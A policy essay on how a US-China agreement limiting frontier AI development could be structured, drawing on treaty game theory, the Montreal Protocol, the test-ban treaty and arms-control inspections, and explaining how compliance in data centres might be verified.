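Let *b* be 3 and *c* be 10. If all eight states comply, each gets 24 − 10 = 14, compared with zero without a treaty. But a state that leaves while the other seven keep complying gets 21. The seven still get 11 each, so they would lose by abandoning the treaty to punish the one that left. Others then have the same reason to leave.

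The departures stop at four members, when each gets 12 − 10 = 2. If one more left, the remaining three would each get 9 − 10 = −1, so they would abandon the agreement and everyone would return to zero. A member that leaves therefore loses 2. No fifth state wants to join, since it gets 12 outside and would get only 5 inside. The size of the smallest coalition worth keeping is *c/b* rounded up, which here is 10/3 rounded up to 4. In this model, that is also the largest coalition that lasts.

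| Cost of complying (*b* = 3) | Coalition that holds | Total gain to the eight states | Total gain if all eight complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 40 | 160 |
| 10 | 4 | 56 | 112 |
| 22 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 25 | None, since it would need 9 | 0 | −8 |

With a cost of 25, nine states would have to comply before any of them gained, so no treaty holds among eight. The eight lose nothing by this, because a treaty that all of them obeyed would leave each worse off. The other rows are more discouraging, because all eight states join when there is little to gain and only two join when there is most to gain. If compliance costs little, two states can profit from the treaty by themselves, so they cannot credibly threaten to drop it if the others stay out.

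### Different duties for different states

In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) argues that reluctant members dilute a treaty only if every member must do the same thing. If the terms can differ, a reluctant state can make a small cut while the others make large ones. If he is right, drafters need not begin with a small, committed group just because few states will agree to deep terms.

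His example has five states. Without a treaty, four of them each emit one unit of pollution and the fifth emits two, for a total of 6. If a treaty includes the fifth state, that state cuts its emissions by only a third, but the total falls to about 2.2. If the other four exclude it, the total is about 3.5. The four also cut their own emissions less, because the fifth state no longer gives them anything in return for cutting more.

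Gilligan assumes, however, that if any invited state refuses, everyone must return to negotiations, so no state can stay out while the others proceed. In his own example, the fifth state would be better off outside a treaty among the other four. He shows that a reluctant member need not weaken a treaty, but he does not answer Barrett's question of why it would join.

Negotiators can vary what they demand as well as how much. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) argue in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* that depth has several dimensions, so a simple choice between depth and membership is probably misleading. An AI agreement could require extensive disclosure but set a generous training limit, or do the reverse.

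According to Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, offering every state the same deal wastes incentives on states that would have complied for less, but negotiating a separate deal with each takes far more work. For AI, a workable compromise might be to divide states into a few classes with different obligations. The United States and China would accept limits on frontier training, the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines would report where these go, and countries with no large data centres would promise only to report any that companies build there. Countries in this last class, such as Brazil, would then have little reason to fear the agreement and few obligations they could fail to meet.

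### Where AI departs from the models

Barrett models states as identical, and he notes that two of them can always sustain cooperation if it is worth having. Since most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, an AI agreement could start with this easier case of two states, but it would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause would probably last a couple of years before someone else did.

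A late entrant could also do more damage than a polluter. Emissions cuts by four of eight states still make the air cleaner, but if seven states stop short of superintelligence and the eighth builds it, the seven may only have delayed its arrival.

The gains from AI also depend on being ahead. Take two states with *b* = 3 and *c* = 4, so that each gets 2 if both comply. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheater gets 3 in that round. Suppose the cheater also gains a lead worth 5 per round. It then gets 8 instead of 2, and the other state can respond only by dropping the agreement. If the lead lasts one round, the cheater loses 6 over three rounds without the agreement, which cancels its gain. If the lead is permanent, the cheater gets 5 in every later round, more than the 2 it would get from cooperating, and the threat of ending the agreement no longer deters it. States therefore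 have to be able to detect cheating on an AI agreement before it produces a lasting lead.

All this assumes that governments see stronger AI as a prize. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a government that understood the danger would want to join a ban and help enforce it, because building superintelligence would be suicide. In Barrett's framework, a state would then gain more than it lost from its own restraint, so it would stop even if nobody else did. Similarly, Barrett found that rich countries gained so much from banning ozone-damaging gases that each would have wanted to do so alone.

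The website acknowledges that a government may instead see a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of disaster, and might take the gamble. It says other states may need to use force against a government that does. Its prediction that nearly every government would join therefore depends partly on threats, which a later government could misuse. An agreement that depends on every government sharing one forecast is fragile, so it is safer to choose terms that a sceptical government could also accept.

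### Stages and conditions

Dividing an agreement into stages reduces what a state can lose by trusting the other side. Suppose each of two states gives up 10 units of benefit by complying fully, and gains 15 if the other complies too. If a state does everything at once and its partner cheats, it loses 10. If the two proceed in five equal steps, with a reliable check after each, it loses only 2 before it discovers the cheating.

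The United States and China could first register data centres with at least 10,000 chips. Each would compare the other's list with satellite images and electricity use, and they would move on to centres with 1,000 chips only once both had accepted the lists. If one list looked incomplete, the process would pause, but the agreement shouldn't treat the failed check as a breach in itself. Otherwise, each stage would add another deadline that a hostile government could use against a state that was trying to comply.

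Each stage should also be worth having even if the next one never comes. Friedman reports that Plan A's own analysis put the chance that such an agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. He favours starting with narrow duties, limited inspections and concessions that a state can reverse. Disclosing a data centre's location is harder to reverse than closing it, because rivals will still know where it is after the government reopens it.

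Governments that are afraid to go first can make conditional commitments. Each could promise, for example, to open the same share of its large data centres to inspectors as the other does. Economists have studied similar promises for climate policy, in which each country offers to match part of other countries' emissions cuts. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* warns that such promises are only "cheap talk" if governments are free to go back on them. To make them firm, it relies on the rule that treaties bind their parties.

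If the condition is an event, such as an AI system's escape, the parties have to agree on whether it has happened, when one of them may be embarrassed by it or want to exploit it. Agreeing would be easier if the first consequence were mild. For example, a serious escape could oblige both governments to meet within days and exchange technical reports, while stopping training for longer would require a joint decision.

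### Benefits, payments and trade

Nearly every country joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out ozone-destroying chemicals, and it is the usual model for drawing in reluctant states. Its members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund financed by richer members covered their additional costs.

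Barrett (2000) explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* why the Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade was believable. Trade bans usually hurt the countries that impose them. But the protocol's members worried that factories would move to countries outside it, so they had their own reason to ban trade with those countries. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other parties signaled that they might restrict trade, and the threat worked.

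The same approach would suit chips. If members capped training while other countries did not, companies would have reason to build their next data centres in those countries. Members could guard against this by refusing to sell chips to non-members, which would also press them to join. Few countries make advanced chips, so a small group could carry out the threat. Outsiders might not believe a threat to cut off all trade, because carrying it out would cost members so much.

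A ban on chip sales would put much less pressure on China. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips for years, which Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes as a containment strategy, and China is building its own chip industry. Washington has already carried out much of this threat, so it would gain more influence by offering to relax the restrictions.

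Trade pressure also works only if enough states join the agreement. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) concludes that linking trade to a shared problem produces at best a coordination game, in which each state's best choice depends on what the others do. Every other state wants to join an agreement that includes most chip producers, but states lose little by staying out of one that includes hardly any, so it may never grow.

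Barrett adds that sanctions are acceptable only against states that benefit from a treaty without contributing. That justification does not cover a country that has no stake in the problem and would lose heavily by joining, and in the Montreal Protocol the payments helped make the trade threat fair. For AI, Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries might value computing time more than cash, particularly if they could use it for hospitals and schools.

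According to Barrett, payments have almost no effect on how much cooperation states can sustain if nothing makes the rich countries keep paying. In the Montreal Protocol, payments mainly replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions with the problem of getting them to pay poorer countries to cut theirs. Under an AI agreement, the United States could promise Kenya twenty years of computing time and stop providing it after an election. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes that countries first pay into a common fund, then get money back as they cut emissions. This is meant to reward them for joining, staying and complying. In an AI version, the leading states could place computing capacity or money with a neutral body before other governments give anything up.

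### Starting low and tightening later

The first version of the Montreal Protocol required much less than later ones. Rich countries had to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying gases by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. The treaty now lets a two-thirds majority speed up cuts in chemicals it already covers. That majority must include majorities of both the developing countries and the other parties. The faster cuts bind every party without a new ratification. Controls on new chemicals need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

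Downs and his colleagues doubt that the protocol required much change, because companies had made most of the early cuts before governments ratified it. Cheaper substitutes made each later step easier. AI developers have no comparable substitute for a frontier model, so a modest first limit might not lead to a stricter one as easily.

Research on trade gives some support to starting with modest obligations. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups with differing preferences end up with shallow first agreements, but expect this trade-off to disappear in follow-up agreements. However, *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that broad, shallow agreements tend to be short-lived, although a small coalition can grow over time.

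An AI agreement probably needs a procedure for tightening its limits, because better algorithms make a fixed threshold weaker each year. But a government may refuse to join if others can make its obligations harsher without its consent, and a majority could vote for a limit that it knew one member could not meet. The Montreal Protocol's separation of adjustments from amendments could help. A large majority of members could lower an existing training threshold, within a range fixed in the treaty and with a year's notice. A new kind of duty, such as limits on research, would require each state's consent.

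### When an agreement takes effect

A state that ratifies early risks carrying the burden alone. In the example with eight states and a cost of 10, the first three to comply would each lose 1. The treaty can protect them by taking effect only after four states ratify it. This rule therefore affects which states will join, and drafters can get it badly wrong.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, shows how a few states can keep a widely accepted treaty from entering into force. It opened for signature in September 1996 and cannot enter into force until 44 named states with nuclear reactors or research facilities have ratified it. According to CTBTO (2026), the body that prepares for the treaty's entry into force, 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified, but the treaty still needs ratification by nine of the 44: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel,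 North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

The list gave each of the 44 states a veto. Johnson's *Options to facilitate CTBT Entry into Force* (2018) names Russia, Britain, Pakistan and Egypt as the list's loudest supporters in the negotiations. India had opposed the text and objected to being on the list. According to SIPRI's *'Unfinished business' on the anniversary of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, India was one of three states that voted against the treaty when the UN General Assembly adopted it with 158 votes in favour.

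The remaining states then waited for one another to ratify. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. When Johnson visited Beijing in 2012, officials told her that China would ratify once American ratification was certain. They had considered ratifying first, but feared that Washington would accept the concession and give nothing in return, and that China would lose its leverage, as they thought Russia had by ratifying in 2000. Indian officials saw no point in reopening the question until the United States and China had ratified, and Pakistan had tied its position to India's. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify.

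Although the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, it has achieved much of its purpose. Countries have tested nuclear weapons on only ten occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 in the five decades before, and only North Korea has done so this century. More than 90 percent of the planned 337 monitoring facilities are running. But no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force, so the parties lack their best means of settling a doubtful case. Lacking inspections would be a much greater problem for an AI agreement, because satellites cannot detect what a chip is computing.

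The Montreal Protocol had a more practical rule, under which no single small country could delay its entry into force. It needed eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It took effect in January 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together represented 82 percent of consumption, according to Gilligan.

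An AI agreement could not simply copy this with a share of computing power. If the invented stocks were 10 million advanced chips in the United States, 2 million in China and 3 million elsewhere, the United States would have exactly two-thirds of the total, so the agreement could take effect with the United States as its only large member. China's 13 percent would be too small to block that.

It would make more sense for the agreement to take effect once the United States and China have ratified it, along with a few of the countries that control the chip supply chain, such as any three of five. Either leader could then block the agreement, but it would achieve little without both. They could exchange ratifications on the same day to avoid waiting for each other, which has held up the test ban. Because the agreement would already restrain both leaders, other states joining it would have less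 reason to suspect that the leaders had written it only for others.

Even this short list could be too long to win the two-thirds majority that ratifying a formal treaty requires in the US Senate. Johnson describes provisional application, a partial way around ratification delays in which states that have ratified agree to apply the treaty among themselves while they wait for the rest. An AI agreement could provide for this from the start. Registers and notices of large training runs could begin at signature, and binding limits and inspections could follow when the agreement enters into force.

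### Dividing the gains between Washington and Beijing

None of these tools settles how far ahead the United States should be at the start or end of the agreement. Friedman thinks Plan A fails on this question. It would give China access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. The terms most likely to attract Beijing are therefore also the most likely to make Washington reject the deal. If the agreement instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment that inspectors helped to enforce. Better verification would not help, because each government could be sure the other was complying and still dislike the result.

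An invented example shows how this can prevent a deal that both sides need. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100. A race has a 20 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets everything. The United States thinks it has a 75 percent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, so the race is worth 0.8 × 75 = 60 to it. If China agrees with that estimate, its own chance is 25 percent and the race is worth only 20 to it. Any deal that gives the United States between 60 and 80 would then suit both.

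But suppose Beijing puts its own chance at 60 percent. It will then want at least 48 percent, while Washington still wants 60. Those minimums add up to 108 percent, so no deal is possible, although both governments believe the race is dangerous. If both came to think that the chance of catastrophe was 40 percent, Washington's minimum would fall to 45 percent and Beijing's to 36. Washington would then accept an equal split, which is roughly where Plan A ends and which it would have rejected before.

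To explain why China would accept an intrusive agreement, the AI Futures Project relies mainly on China expecting to lose the AI race. In its scenario, the United States has a clear lead in AI and a large advantage in computing power by 2029, and Beijing grows more afraid of falling behind as the systems improve. The review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that Chinese leaders would see it that way. It puts the American lead in models at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, power plants, industrial robots and much else. The American lead might shrink, or it might matter less than the scenario assumes. Even if the lead were about to prove decisive, a confident Chinese government might not believe that in time to accept the agreement.

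In reply, the AI Futures Project concedes that its argument would be much weaker if China caught up or failed to see the danger in a gap of a few months. But it adds that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since the party falling behind generally does. This is a fair answer, but it shows only that one of the two should usually be interested, and an agreement needs both at the same time. Two governments that each expect to win will both refuse, but they may both accept if they are unsure who will win, which is a reason to negotiate before the outcome of the race becomes clear.

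Chinese leaders might also understand the risks and still refuse. Friedman suggests that they could prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in a consortium that exposes their research, limits their military and weakens the Party. More information about AI's dangers would not necessarily change that preference.

The Washington Naval Treaty shows that a state can accept a lower limit than its rivals for a while. It set the tonnage of American, British and Japanese battleships at a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan agreed partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build up most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made its smaller fleet safer at home. By 1934 Japanese leaders regarded the ratio as a humiliation, and Japan gave notice that it would leave. China could likewise come to reject an agreement that locked in an American lead in AI, especially if its industry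 kept growing while its quota stayed the same.

Friedman would begin with measures that hardly affect the lead, such as crisis hotlines, notices of large training runs, shared tests for specific dangerous capabilities, and human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. He also mentions relaxing export controls in return for Chinese commitments. That would give Beijing something it wants, but Washington could not take back chips already shipped. It could instead let Chinese companies rent computing power in monitored data centres abroad under yearly licences, which it could decline to renew if China stopped complying.

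## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

A government that opens a site to inspectors usually reveals more than whether it is keeping an agreement. Inspectors also see how the site is guarded, what else happens there and how good the equipment is. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to limits on weapons. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

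Suppose a state would gain 20 by cheating undetected and lose 10 if its rival caught it. With a probability of detection *p*, its expected gain is

*20 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 20 − 30p,*

so cheating stops paying once *p* is above two-thirds. Spies and satellites alone give the rival a 30 percent chance of detection. Inspectors could raise it to 70 percent, but the state believes that any inspection good enough to reach 50 percent would expose weaknesses in its defences. The two governments then can't agree, even if both would prefer a deal to an arms race.

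The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s could be checked without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, which Britain resisted. In 1932 the Admiralty admitted that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know.

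### Why AI data centres are hard to open

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) sorts technologies by how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, and by how closely the two are intertwined. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the uses are intertwined. AI has both problems. The same chips can run a shopping assistant or software that plans an air campaign, and the Pentagon buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which also serve banks and hospitals.

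An inspector looking for a forbidden training run might come across customer records, intelligence work or a model's weights. A valuable training method may be short enough for an inspector to memorise.

Equal inspection rights may also be riskier for one of the two leading countries than for the other. Coe and Vaynman point out that inspections are less risky for a state with a free press and privately run sites than for one whose government conceals its affairs and runs the sites itself. China is closer to the second kind of state, so Beijing could object to an inspection clause that Washington considers fair.

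Large data centres are a better place to start than most alternatives because outsiders can detect, measure and withhold computing power, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons to face severe political obstacles.

### What could be checked, and how

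Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four questions:

1. Did the declared training and use of AI models happen as described?
2. Do the declared models, data and code comply with the rules?
3. Does the declared work account for everything that known data centres did?
4. Does anyone have hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips?

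A cheating state will look for whatever inspectors are worst at checking. Perfect monitoring of every known data centre would do little to catch a forbidden training run in an unknown one.

| Method | What it can detect | What it may give away | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | New chips and their buyers | Who is buying, including armed forces | Good for new chips, poor for resold ones |
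| Satellite images and power data | Large sites and heavy use | Locations, perhaps the timing of military activity | Good for large sites |
| On-site inspection | Number and type of chips, wiring | Layout, guarding, equipment designs | Good for counting, poor for showing what chips compute |
| Security features in chips | What software a chip runs | Code and data, if the logs are too detailed | Some in common use, but not secure enough against a state |
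| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Code and customer data | In pilots |
| Re-running samples | False records of training or use | The sampled work, unless the test is sealed | In pilots |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites, research and orders to lie | Staff names and unrelated secrets | Usable now, reliability unknown |

Factory records, satellite images and site visits mostly help to find and count chips. A power meter adds a rough check on how heavily the chips are used. If a company declares that a data centre was half idle in March but the meter shows it near full load, the company needs to explain the difference. The meter cannot show whether the extra work was a forbidden training run or heavier use by customers, and a small run could fall within its margin of error.

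Monitoring the chips themselves could in principle give the fullest view of what they do. A chip with secure boot runs only software that carries an approved digital signature. With confidential computing, it can also encrypt its work and issue a signed statement of what code it has loaded. But a government relying on these features has to trust the company that built them. Beijing would worry that Nvidia had left a back door for American intelligence, and Washington would worry that Huawei had left one for Chinese intelligence.

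A network tap avoids some of this because it is a separate device on the cables between chips, and experts from both sides can examine it before it is installed. Training across many machines normally requires them to exchange large updates, while answering a text question involves little traffic. A full update for a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, is a trillion bytes and takes about 28 hours to send over a connection capped at 10 megabytes per second. A large run needs thousands of updates, so a cap could slow training greatly while leaving a chatbot usable. But developers can compress updates and send them less often, and nobody knows how well that would work at frontier scale.

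The most ambitious method is to repeat some of the declared work and see whether the results match. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a version that keeps the work itself secret:

1. As the chips run, the data centre keeps records of the work and gives the inspectors only signed hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing the file changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
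2. The inspectors later pick some records at random, and the data centre enters them into a sealed computer.
3. That computer checks the records against the hashes, repeats the work and discloses only a result in a format both sides agreed in advance.

The data centre cannot invent a better story afterwards, because the hashes already commit it to one. Nor does it need to open many records. If it falsified a share *f* of them, the chance that *n* random samples miss every false one is

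*(1 − f)ⁿ.*

If 1 percent of a data centre's records are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, whether the centre holds a million records or a billion. *Fides*, an open-source program for testing such schemes, simulated a cheat who hid training steps among a data centre's ordinary work. Sampling had about a 46 percent chance of catching the cheat in any one period and more than a 99.7 percent chance over ten. The simulation used synthetic records, so it shows that the arithmetic works but gives little evidence of how real hardware would behave. Rounding can also make chips give slightly different answers to the same calculation, which makes an honest repeat hard to tell from a false one.

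Monitoring with network taps still requires physical access. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats guards and inspections as a prerequisite, because someone has to check that the taps are on the right cables and that no cable bypasses them. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to chips at first, then reduce inspections as tamper-resistant monitoring improves.

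People can reveal things that no device records, such as a site left off the register or an order to falsify logs. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the quickest methods to set up, but how well these work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If 500 people knew of a hidden project and each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would report it that year would be about 92 percent, compared with 14 percent if only 30 people knew.

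A police state can keep a programme secret far better than this calculation suggests. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme from the early 1970s, and the first senior defector from it reached Britain only in 1989. Interviews also create a risk, because a list of a country's best AI engineers would be just as useful to a foreign intelligence service that wanted to recruit them as to inspectors.

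### How much of this exists

Astral Codex Ten describes Plan A's monitoring technology as one to two years from being ready. The project's own assessment is less encouraging. Friedman reports that it lists core work on physical inspection, trustworthy reporting, large-scale monitoring and protection against side channels as not started or not on track. (A side channel is an unintended signal, such as a flicker in power use, that someone can use to smuggle data out.)

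The detailed grades appear to come from Amodo Design, a company in Sheffield that is building a prototype of the system. *Fides* summarises Amodo's grades for 17 pieces of engineering work as four active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. These counts add up to 18, not 17, so the exact split is unclear, but most of the work was clearly behind. The uncertain item was wiping a machine's memory and proving that nothing remains.

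Few people are doing this work. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, estimated in August 2026 that it occupied about 15 full-time engineers worldwide and had received less than £15 million. He was asking the British government to fund the field, so he had an interest in making it look neglected. His numbers are believable, though, because *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop that spring that drew only about 40 people, and reports that efforts to build the field were just beginning. One to two years is probably optimistic unless governments spend much more.

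The first pilots are small. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a test of taps and repeated calculations on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has set up racks for attack by a government-funded team, which publishes the results even when a method fails. A suspicious government would find it much easier to accept a method that has survived such attacks.

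Drafters should word an agreement to account for the fact that no tamper-proof monitors exist yet. A treaty that required them within 180 days would put states in breach even if they had stopped all training, and MIRI's 120-day deadline for small chip clusters would have a similar effect.

A better clause would start the duty only after a device had passed a joint trial in which experts from both sides tried to defeat it. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to compare methods. Until a device passed, the parties would use cruder checks, such as resident inspectors, disconnected cables or switched-off chips. Because these checks are more of a nuisance, a government would have less reason to stall by rejecting every new device.

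*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of lessons for AI from nuclear agreements, also recommends starting with an incomplete system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they had the political will. It concludes that, with substantial preparation, checking compliance with AI agreements would be about as hard as the nuclear problems states have already managed, and harder without that preparation.

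### Can inspectors tell a compliant programme from a cheating one?

*AI Dialogue with China*, published by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, before a Trump-Xi summit in 2026, argues that the United States and China should talk about AI but sign nothing binding. It says that AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage for inspectors to measure, and that a research programme that complies with a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. It cites as warnings Japan, which left the naval treaties while the other parties' fleets were still built around the limits, and the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme.

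An agreement can limit the number of operations in a training run rather than the model's size, which R Street rightly calls a poor guide to the model's abilities. Such a limit is fairly close to a limit on ships' tonnage, because a very large run needs too many chips to hide easily.

Smaller runs are a different matter. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips working for several months. Taking that to mean at least 2,000 H100s for 90 days, at the speed assumed earlier for such chips, the smallest run they aim to catch is

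*2,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations.*

Even 1,000 H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a month, so a state could exceed that limit several times over without reaching the scale that these methods cover. Runs of this size can produce capable models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, according to Scher and colleagues.

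Distinguishing training from ordinary use is also getting harder. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the good attempts. While a model is producing those attempts, the chips do much the same work as when it serves customers, so inspectors would have to find out whether the attempts are then used for training.

R Street's objection is close to correct for algorithmic research, which a few people can do with modest equipment. Plan A responds by proposing total research transparency. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that this would make checking a company's practices almost trivial.

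The author had just helped run an audit under current conditions, where METR had to justify every question in advance and companies could redact their answers. A friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the plans. The author acknowledges that full openness would expose companies' extremely valuable trade secrets. It would also do nothing about a secret team that never joined the open system.

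The historical examples suggest a narrower lesson than R Street draws. Japan gave formal notice that it was leaving the naval treaties, so better inspection would not have helped much. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and it covered work that small laboratories can do. A treaty that banned AI research but provided no way to check compliance would have the same weakness. A treaty that limited only very large training runs would be much closer to the naval treaties, under which other powers could detect a new battleship but not a cruiser a few thousand tons too heavy.

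### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It was very effective at first, overseeing the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. But it borrowed its experts from national governments and depended on those governments, above all the United States, for intelligence about where to look.

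At the same time, the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials acknowledged in January 1999 that US intelligence officers had worked undercover on the teams. According to press reports that year, American technicians had also hidden listening devices in the commission's remote-camera system to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

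The inspectors could hardly have avoided the regime's most sensitive places, because Saddam's Special Security Organisation was responsible both for hiding weapons programmes and for keeping him alive. His palaces were big enough to conceal serious weapons work, but inspecting them could also reveal how he protected himself. UNSCOM had begun to intercept Iraqi communications to find out how Iraq was deceiving it, and the same recordings could help someone planning a coup.

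Recordings of Saddam's meetings, captured after the 2003 invasion, show him and his officials discussing whether a new inspection request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved the palaces or the security organisation. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Senior American officials nevertheless took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

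In December 1998 the inspectors withdrew, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Iraq never let UNSCOM back in. A year later the Security Council replaced it with a commission whose staff were UN employees, but Iraq kept the new inspectors out until November 2002. Without inspections for almost four years, American analysts relied largely on the presumption that Iraq was still hiding things because it had been so good at hiding them.

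Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the risk to his security, Saddam would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. That goes too far, because British records from July 2002 show that ministers thought Bush had already decided to attack. But the spying did give Iraq a real reason to obstruct inspectors, which made its obstruction useless as evidence of hidden weapons.

The same thing could easily happen under an AI agreement. MIRI's draft would place American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's data centres, and both governments would be under great pressure to use them to spy. It would be safer to use inspectors who work for an international body and have no duty to report to their own governments. Governments could pass tips to that body, but it should give them only its findings on compliance.

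### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, offers a partial remedy. Any member can ask for a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including a military base. The inspected state has to let the team in, but it may negotiate over what they see, an arrangement called managed access. Among other things, it may:

- remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers
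- limit chemical tests to whether a listed substance is present
- let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings or rooms at random instead of entering all of them
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to a particular area.

A government that restricts an inspector's access must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in some other way. If it covers a radar set, for instance, it might let the inspector measure the covered object to show that it could not be a chemical reactor.

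Britain tried such methods at its own sensitive sites while states were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. Milton describes mock inspections in 1988 and 1990 that tested whether the country could prove compliance without giving away secrets. Inspectors have since made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants under rules that protect trade secrets. But no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so managed access at a secret military site has not been tested in the situations where mistrust would be greatest.

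The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how much an instrument can help when it reveals only what inspectors need to know. The United States had first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised it could not tolerate Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring at only one missile factory in each country. At the Soviet factory, the Americans used a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments judged the arrangement good enough.

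In a data centre, the operator could cover racks used by the armed forces, and inspectors could pick 20 racks out of 400 at random. Each instrument would show only whether the declared work matched the records. To guard against hidden transmitters, the side that built the instruments could bring several identical ones, and the other side could choose some to take apart and others to use.

The timing of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention is harder to copy for AI. The convention lets a state keep a challenge inspection team outside a site for up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country. Traces of a nerve agent can survive a hurried clean-up in that time, but an operator can delete a training run much sooner. Managed access to a data centre would therefore work only if the operator had already committed to hashes of its records, which would serve as evidence in the way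 chemical residue does. Agreements need some monitoring from the beginning and cannot rely on visits made only after a suspicion arises.

A government might still insist on keeping inspectors out of some sites. Whether an agreement can allow this depends on how low its training limit is. A country with 1,000 H100s in closed military sites could break a limit of 10²⁴ operations within a month, but it would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶.

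## Deciding whether a state has broken the agreement

Someone has to decide whether the readings, records and suspicions that monitoring produces amount to a breach. A government that wants a war gains a great deal by controlling that decision. A rival's refusal to join an agreement gives the government only a grievance, but an official finding that the rival is secretly building dangerous AI lets it claim to be enforcing the agreement when it attacks. If the rules let the government make that finding itself, it doesn't have to convince anyone else first.

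Honest officials can also accuse the wrong state, because most alarms will come from sites that have done nothing wrong.

### What an alarm proves

Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 data centres are cheating. A test catches 95 percent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest sites. On average it flags 9.5 of the 10 cheats and 49.5 of the 990 honest sites, so the chance that a flagged site is cheating is

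*9.5 / (9.5 + 49.5) = 0.16.*

The test flags about 59 sites, and only 16 percent of them are in violation. If inspectors then give those 59 a second, independent test that is equally accurate, it flags about 11 or 12 of them, and roughly 78 percent of these are in violation.

| Tests failed | Cheats flagged | Honest sites flagged | Share guilty | Cheats missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
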